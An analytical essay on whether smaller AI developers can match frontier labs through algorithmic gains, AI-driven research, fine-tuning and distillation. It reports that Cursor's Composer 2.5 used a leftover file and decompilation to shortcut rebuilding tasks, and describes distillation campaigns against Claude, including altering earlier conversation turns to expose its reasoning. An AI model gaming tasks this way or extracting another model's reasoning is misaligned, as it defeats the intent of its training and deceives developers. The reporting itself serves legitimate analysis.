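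One reason is that finding new methods itself takes compute. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a developer can only find out by testing it in a large model. The leaders can run more of these tests and pay more for researchers. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models, though perhaps poorer developers could have found the same ideas.

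Copying looks more promising. Some of the reasoning models that followed o1 took several times less training compute. Just knowing that a result is possible can save the follower a lot of wasted effort. But even if the follower understood the method on the day of release, it would still have to train its own model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving its own models in the meantime. The leader can also copy the follower, which is especially easy when the follower publishes its weights and methods, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do.

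Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though it doesn't rule this out. It thinks training on a leader's outputs may reduce the gap by a factor of several, but probably not ten. Tang Jie of Zhipu, who has reason to argue the opposite, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. He said this before GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came out, and those models have weakened his claim somewhat. They aren't evidence that a tenth of the compute is enough, because nobody has established how much compute went into them.

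The leaders may soon gain a further advantage, because developers increasingly use their own models to do research, and a company with more chips can run more copies of a better model. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the benefit as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, the capability gap could widen even with the same ratio between the companies' compute.

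Small budgets have achieved the most with systems built for a single domain. In late 2020 Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, but it didn't publish the details until the following July. By then a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold from a rough description of the design. Using results from a standard competition, Epoch AI scores RoseTTAFold at 80 percent and AlphaFold 2 at 90 percent for how closely their predictions matched the real structures.

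RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 chips, or about 43,000 chip-hours. Even at $3 an hour, that would cost less than $130,000, roughly the salary of a junior researcher at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half of its figure for AlphaFold 2. That AlphaFold 2 figure is some thirty times the estimate for AlphaFold that Pilz and colleagues cited. RoseTTAFold's academic developers got close to the frontier in protein structure prediction but didn't reach it.

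No team with a budget near that size has come close to the leading models in general capability. Olmo 3 is strong for its size, but the models that compete with the leaders on coding and long tasks come from companies with hundreds of staff, large clusters, or both. A developer can produce a model that many customers would accept in place of Claude without Anthropic's budget, but on the evidence so far it needs far more than the few million dollars that a final run can cost.

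## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and who gains

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a small team that can't afford to match today's best model may be able to in a year or two. Researchers mostly agree that the compute needed falls quickly, but their estimates of the rate differ enormously, and small training runs may not get the full benefit.

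### How researchers estimate the rate

Most estimates start from a list of existing models, with each model's training compute, capability and release date. A 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post, which represents its author's views and not the organisation's, reviewed these estimates and described two ways of using such a list.

The simpler way is to pick a level of capability and track the compute needed to reach it. If one model reaches a certain score with 10^25 FLOP and another reaches it two years later with 10^24, the requirement has fallen tenfold, or about 3.2-fold a year. But few models match in capability, so one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fivefold fall every month, or about 240-million-fold a year, but it is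 more likely that the two companies' methods differed in efficiency at the time.

The alternative is to fit a formula that relates capability to compute and release date across many AI models. This uses more of the data, but the answer depends on the formula. One such formula was based on the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula can't easily separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the resulting rate could be as much as nine times too high.

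In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and for some time other researchers treated that as the standard figure. Later estimates by Scher, by Whitfill and colleagues, and by a second team under Ho are mostly higher. The table gives the figures as Epoch AI's post reports them.

| Estimate | Central figure, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
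| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main model | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison of models | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, alternative regression | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Scher, 2025 | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI's post, 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some are 95 percent intervals and others 80 percent. The three results Ho and colleagues published in 2025 are perhaps the most informative, because the same team got answers that differed by more than a factor of three by changing its method.

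Most of the estimates largely describe pretraining, because companies publish little about the compute they use in post-training. They may therefore leave out large gains, since one estimate suggests that early reasoning models brought improvements on mathematics and science tests equivalent to using about ten times as much compute. Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

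The figure of 10x a year is a loosely held best guess that tries to include post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. A simple comparison gives a lower rate of 2x to 5x a year, based on the improvement from GPT-3 to gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same compute five years later. It is fairly safe to say that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

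### How long a follower has to wait

The rate matters because it sets the time a follower needs to reach today's frontier. Suppose a team has a tenth of the compute that the leader uses now, and never gets any more. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, the team can match the leader's present model once the requirement has fallen tenfold:

t = ln 10 / ln g

The compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years if it falls 3x a year, in one year at 10x, and in about 0.6 years at 50x. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million at the prices used earlier. A year later, with chip prices unchanged, the same capability would cost $75 million if the compute requirement fell threefold, and about $22 million if it fell tenfold.

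Most serious followers also add compute. If the team's compute grows by a factor h each year, the wait becomes:

t = ln 10 / (ln g + ln h)

In their study of where efficiency gains come from, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. The table uses that rate for the follower in the third column and for the leader in the last column.

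| Yearly fall in the requirement | Wait with constant compute | Wait if the follower's compute grows 4.1x a year | Leader's advantage in effective compute when the constant-compute team arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.3 years | 1.1 years | About 1,090x |
| 3x | 2.1 years | 0.9 years | About 190x |
| 10x | 1 year | 0.6 years | 41x |
| 50x | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | About 23x |

The last column shows why a follower can reach today's frontier without catching up with the leader. Better methods that reach both developers raise their effective compute by the same factor, so a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Faster progress gets the follower to each capability level sooner but doesn't narrow the gap. The gap grows if only the leader adds compute, and stays at tenfold if both add it at the same rate.

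The leader's advantage may be smaller than the table suggests, because training compute has grown more slowly recently. If compute stopped growing, the advantage would be tenfold in every row. The waits are probably too short, because the formula assumes that the follower learns each new method immediately, trains its model instantly and gains as much from the method in a small run as the leader does in a large one.

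### What compute contributed to 809 models

Mertens and colleagues tried to separate methods that everyone shares from those that one company keeps to itself. Their 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly as open-weight models on a public leaderboard. For each model they converted the MMLU-Pro score y, corrected for guessing, into log-odds and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

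C is training compute. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to lift a score from 50 to 69 percent. The "period" term captures improvements available to every developer, the "developer" term captures what one company does better than others, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 converts it to powers of ten of compute. The period term for the last nine months is 0.69, so shared progress since the first year of the data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

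That works out to roughly 3.5x a year, close to the 2024 estimate, but the gain wasn't steady. The period term was already 0.70 in the middle period, between October 2023 and June 2024, so the study found no further shared gain after that. The study excluded reasoning models, which may account for much of the later progress.

Differences between companies were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even within the same company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. So a developer can do far better than its compute would predict, but apparently not reliably.

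Compute contributed most to the performance of the top-ranked models. Mertens and colleagues compared the highest-scoring models in the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attribute 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods.

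The 5,000-fold figure needs some care because it relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is forty times the level that Epoch AI thinks Grok-3, released the same month, was the first to pass. The figure also starts from Llama 2, a low baseline because OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. When the researchers dropped the models with outside compute estimates, compute still accounted for most of the growth at the frontier, though the exact percentages are less certain than that conclusion.

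Below the frontier, the compute needed fell quickly. Among major developers' models, the least compute used to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, a modest level that a model had passed by January 2023, fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 FLOP to about 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared methods and Nvidia's own techniques contributed about equally. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it. The 50-fold figure leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, so a team without such a model couldn't have done the same.

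When small developers are included, the compute needed fell close to 8,000-fold. This number deserves less weight because Mertens and colleagues mention it without publishing the analysis behind it, and because a single unusual model can set a minimum of this kind. Still, some of the models that reached that modest level with the least compute evidently came from small developers, which would worry a regulator if the dangerous level were equally modest.

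Specialised abilities may take less compute to improve. On a test of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times as much compute, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models widened from 41-fold to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had concentrated on mathematics. A small team that wants only one ability could do the same.

### Methods that work better in large runs

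The catch-up calculation applies the same efficiency gain to every developer. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues published experiments suggesting that the gain depends heavily on the size of the training run.

The researchers first removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, although multiplying the separate gains would suggest 21.7 times. By contrast, the 2024 estimate implied a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

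To explain the difference, they compared two designs at several sizes: the transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. In the first version of the study, as reported in Epoch AI's post, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the advantage kept growing with compute at that rate, the leader's efficiency gain from switching to transformers would have been about 2.6 times that of a developer with a tenth of the compute.

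A change in how developers split their compute between a larger model and more training text also helped big runs more. In the revised version of the study, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in chips at the traditional pace of Moore's law.

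The extrapolation is the weak point. The experiments used models with at most about 29 million parameters and stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, or below 10^17 for the LSTMs. The first version extended the trend to 10^23 FLOP, five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, and estimated a total gain of more than 20,000 times. The revised version stops at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and estimates 3,360 times. Testing an LSTM at those scales would probably be too expensive, so it is unclear whether the trend continues.

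Even if the result is right, it concerns the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which everyone has already made. A new team would start with a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also find that measured efficiency gains depend on which older design is used for comparison. Across a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, efficiency appears to rise 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. How much small teams are disadvantaged in future depends on whether the next important method also favours large runs, and the experiments can't settle that.

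Epoch AI's author attributes more of the efficiency gain to data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs aren't very different. Between the two releases, developers replaced raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about, some of it written by stronger models. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at threefold or less, though they call that figure highly uncertain and didn't test it.

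If data is the main source of progress, a small team has less need of a vast cluster. Better data might help a small training run as much as a large one, and a team can download good datasets that others have published. But the best data is expensive, and a small team may be unable to pay for it. According to Epoch AI's post, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including the practice tasks they use for reinforcement learning.

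### Whether small teams can find the methods themselves

If leaders keep their best methods secret, followers have to discover equivalents. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who later proposed the ban on large training runs, examined how much compute such discoveries take. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 and, for each, added up the compute used for the experiments in the original paper.

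Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations. Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if no researcher could have used more compute than GPT-2 took to train, or more hardware than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

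He concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is encouraging for small teams, since a university group can easily afford eight H100s. But the count treats all innovations as equal, and it leaves out failed experiments, earlier research and the larger tests that show whether a method still works at scale. It also covers only methods that developers made public, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may rely on unpublished ones that took much more compute to find.

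Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median such innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. That is about as much compute as the whole training run for Olmo 3, but 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025. Companies like Zhipu could manage it easily, but most university groups could not.

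In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) is more pessimistic about small teams. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several innovations on a small version of GPT-2. Three of these, which work at any scale, made training about 3.5 times as efficient when combined. Methods whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute, especially the transformer, have brought efficiency gains of 10 to 50 times or more.

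A small team could easily overlook a method whose benefit becomes obvious only in larger models. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs, but its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a great problem. Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress, has replied that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is large by anyone else's standards.

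The transformer's benefit grows with scale, but its inventors didn't need much compute to show that it worked. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017. An outsider with eight chips could in principle find the next such method, but if they published it, the companies with the largest clusters would gain the most.

DeepSeek, a mid-sized developer, used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B. According to Josephson, the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. Five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3 were DeepSeek's own, although he warns that companies tend to cite themselves. DeepSeek had much less compute than its American rivals, but thousands of times more than Barnett's cap would have allowed.

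### When AI does the research

AI systems now do much of the work of finding better methods. This might help small teams, which are short of skilled researchers, or it might help whoever has the best AI and the most chips to run it. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's eleven weeks of work, which drew on about fifteen staff interviews and records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

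METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

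Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is the real reason, the company believes it has useful knowledge that its competitors lack.

Another plausible explanation is that Anthropic's jump in late 2025 came from the same improvement in reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also sped up about twofold in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and bases its 80 percent on what has sustained the pace since. On nostalgebraist's account, AI contributed less to the speedup,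 but even a rich rival needed about a year to get the full benefit of a method it knew existed.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress takes a much larger increase in researchers' output. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods. If each contributed half of past progress and only methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise ninefold, the square of three. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, also allows for ideas getting harder to find, and guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they were about ten times faster.

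A small team can rent a good public model and get some of the same help. But it can't run ten times as many experiments without more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that makes the problem clear:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies a team's labour tenfold and its compute stays the same, progress speeds up about 3.5-fold. If the team also gets ten times the research compute, progress speeds up tenfold. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in step with its researchers' productivity. If it did, 45 percent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI came from compute, and AI's share of the total falls from 80 to 44 percent. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments draw on a separate budget.

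The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get the extra chips as fast as it wanted, which is doubtful when it also has to serve customers. But developers with plenty of compute have the advantage whether Tadepalli or METR is closer to the truth about AI's share.

The leading developers also have better AI to do research with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies apply roughly 10,000 times as much compute to their AI as ordinary users do. The estimate is rough, and a funded start-up isn't an ordinary user, but there is a real difference in scale.

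If none of the leader's extra progress spreads, followers could fall much further behind. Suppose methods had been improving threefold a year and compute growing 4.1-fold, so that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute was 11 months behind. If the leader now makes two years' progress in one while the follower continues at the old rate, the follower will be 23 months behind after a year. It will still reach today's frontier in 11 months, so the danger from a fixed level of capability arrives no later than before.

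How far this could go depends partly on whether better AI can keep improving itself without more compute. According to Epoch AI's post, each improvement in AI researchers would bring the next one faster if doubling all the research effort so far would more than double efficiency. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Efficiency gains of 10x a year make runaway progress look likelier than the older estimate of 3x did, but methods that only help in larger runs make it less likely, because those runs need larger clusters to be built. The post's author expects compute to be a strong constraint. METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further in the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that finding.

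## Fine-tuning and distilling other developers' models

A team that can't afford to create a capability from scratch may still be able to get it by training an open-weight model further, or by training its own model on a stronger model's answers. In either case, another developer has already paid for much of the work.

### Cursor's coding model

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI models write and change software. It long relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell coding tools to the same customers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the pressure this put on Cursor. Cursor reportedly estimated that someone paying Anthropic $200 a month could use about $5,000 worth of computing, an offer that a company buying access at list prices can't match. In March 2026 Cursor released its own coding model, Composer 2.

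Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 rather than training a model from scratch. Its research team says in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it compared several base models before choosing K2.5, partly on how well they predicted Cursor's own code and what they knew about programming. K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token.

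The team began with continued pretraining on text that was mostly code. To check whether this was worthwhile, it gave copies of a smaller model three different amounts of the same training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. Copies that had become better at predicting code earned more reward afterwards.

Cursor then used reinforcement learning to train Composer on programming tasks in close copies of its customers' sessions, with the same tools. Composer tried each task several times, and the training made attempts like the better ones more likely in future. Cursor's team found that both the average attempt and the best of several improved. This suggests that the training added some new ability, although some researchers think this kind of training mainly teaches a model to choose solutions it could already find.

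The table gives each model's scores in percent. Where there are two figures, the first comes from Cursor's own tests (or, for Opus on Terminal-Bench, from the official leaderboard) and the second from the model's developer.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
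| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

Composer 2 came close to two of the leading models of the time, but its gain over Kimi K2.5 depends on the test. It scored 25 points higher on CursorBench, 11 to 14 higher on Terminal-Bench and only 1 to 9 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' work, so the largest gain came on the test most like the training. Using such a test is reasonable, since real requests are vaguer than the tasks in public benchmarks and need much larger changes to the code. But outsiders can't easily check the result because the test is internal.

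Composer 2.5 was released later in 2026 and used the same base model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company trained it on 25 times as many artificial tasks. In some of these, a model deleted a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild it so that the program's tests passed. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, puts Composer 2.5 within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on both public benchmarks. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by two points on SWE-bench Multilingual but trailed it on Terminal-Bench, 69.3 percent to 82.7. DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on a coding index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

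These results are good evidence that a company can fine-tune an open-weight model to near the frontier in one domain, but they provide little evidence about general ability. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 "won't help you do your taxes" or write poems.

The training also produced behaviour that Moonshot had no chance to test for. In one of the rebuilding tasks, Composer 2.5 found a leftover file and used it to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools, but a regulator that examined only the base model would have missed them.

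It might not even have known which base model to examine. Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and confirmed the connection only after others found traces of it. Sanger called the omission "a miss". In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said its use of Kimi was part of an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

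### How much of the compute was Cursor's

Fine-tuning usually takes less compute than pretraining, but Cursor's fine-tuning for its Composer models took more. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, the base model's share fell to 15 percent. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times the base model's compute for Composer 2 and nearly six times for Composer 2.5.

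Cursor has published these shares but not the amounts. A rough minimum follows from the earlier estimate that Kimi K2, the model from which K2.5 developed, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was 15 percent of the total, the calculation is:

total ≈ 3 × 10^24 ÷ 0.15 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Cursor's part would be 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At the earlier price of about $22 million per 10^25 FLOP, that would cost nearly $40 million, not counting failed experiments or salaries. The true cost could be quite a bit higher, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, or lower, because Cursor trained on newer chips with low-precision arithmetic. K2.5 also took more compute than K2, which would raise the total.

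Even this minimum is a fifth of 10^26 FLOP, a level that Anthropic says most of its frontier models don't exceed. Judged by its training run, Cursor may not have been a small team. It wasn't short of money either. The Decoder reports that it had more than a million daily users and was negotiating an investment that would value it at about $50 billion.

In April 2026, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. Cursor said it had wanted to push its training much further but had "been bottlenecked by compute". Each increase in compute had given it a better model, and SpaceX could offer the Colossus data centres that xAI had built.

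The two companies then began to train a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute of Composer 2.5. On the estimate above, that is at least 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Cursor said they would use Colossus 2, which has the computing power of a million H100s. That is more than half of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total computing power.

In July SpaceX released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor's announcement again emphasised access to chips (Cursor, 2026).

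Cursor had a strong coding model, a large income and data from a million users, so it might have kept fine-tuning other developers' models. It gave this up for a larger training run of its own, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning removes the need for scale. But Cursor also had commercial reasons to sell, so its decision doesn't prove that fine-tuning had reached a limit. A team that wanted only a dangerous level of skill in one domain could also stop much earlier than a company competing with Anthropic for customers.

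### What a student model keeps

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model, can be much cheaper. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn from that as well as from the answers.

The clearest results come from DeepSeek, which used its R1 model's outputs to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Those models are also open-weight. The table gives the scores that Epoch AI compiled on AIME, a difficult math competition; MATH, a set of somewhat easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

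| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on AIME. Its GPQA score is worse than it looks, because guessing among four answers would give 25 percent. So how much of a capability a small model can inherit depends heavily on how difficult the task is. The largest student did well on all three tests, though it had nearly as many active parameters as R1. (R1 has far more parameters in total, so the student was still much easier to run.)

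This kind of training takes very little compute. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. By the usual formula, one pass over that much text with a 32-billion-parameter student takes:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about a four-hundredth of what GPT-3 took, and would cost less than $2,000 at the prices used earlier. This cost excludes what Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the student model and what DeepSeek had paid for the teacher.

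Buying a model's answers can cost more than training on them. Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens, so 4 billion tokens would have cost $100,000, which a start-up and many university groups could easily afford.

### How much compute distillation saves

The cost of one distillation run doesn't show how much compute a developer saves on a model meant to compete across many tasks. Models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models' scores with several times less pretraining compute on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Epoch AI finds that difference suspicious. A saving that depends so much on the test probably comes partly from training that suits particular tests.

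Broader comparisons suggest a smaller effect. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models it distilled them from, and people often can't see much difference. In head-to-head comparisons, voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

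This is why Epoch AI tentatively expects a several-fold saving in compute rather than a tenfold one. With a fourfold saving, a team with a tenth of the leaders' compute would perform as if it had two-fifths of their compute. The saving could be much larger for a single narrow ability.

Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning. According to Nathan Lambert, a writer on open models cited by Epoch AI, a model generally has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well in many kinds of environment. A follower therefore still needs practice tasks, software to run them and chips. But a strong teacher model can help by writing the tasks or grading the student's attempts. Anthropic says some of its competitors have used Claude for both.

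### The dispute over Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts and mixed it with ordinary requests.

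The three companies reportedly wanted different things. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and used the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind Claude's earlier answers. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

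Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, which Lambert thought enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. Even if all of them were output tokens, they would cost $2.5 million at Opus 4.6's list price, less than 2 percent of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would have totaled little more than a billion tokens.

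Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other data, in some cases to named researchers. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies. It also argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for controls on exporting chips to China, which it already supported. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard practice. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widespread when a developer uses its own models, but it objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission in this case.

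In September three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made much broader accusations in a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu as well as the original three, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. They alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and K2 on data from GPT-4o. If the K2 claim is right, Composer 2, an American product, inherited something from OpenAI through Moonshot.

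The warning lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after the original versions of both, so the agencies may have meant later updates. More importantly, evidence that a company collected a lot of data doesn't show that most of its model's ability came from that data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. "Core" is also hard to accept without qualification, because MiniMax and Zhipu both put most of their research compute into work other than final training runs.

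The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. After Kimi K3's release in July, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). A day after the agencies' warning appeared, the ministry called the allegations groundless and accused the United States of a double standard. It also promised to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report by Chen and Li (2026) for the state-owned Global Times.

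### Attempts to stop it

Developers have done more than governments so far. In February Anthropic described software that looks for suspicious patterns in requests, such as thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. The company also tightened checks on the types of account that distillers had abused most often, including education and start-up accounts, and began sharing information with other AI companies.

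Anthropic reported much better results in October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same reduction for "reasoning tokens", the text in which Claude works through a problem. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026), one of the methods stops users from altering the earlier part of a conversation, a trick that could make Claude reveal its reasoning.

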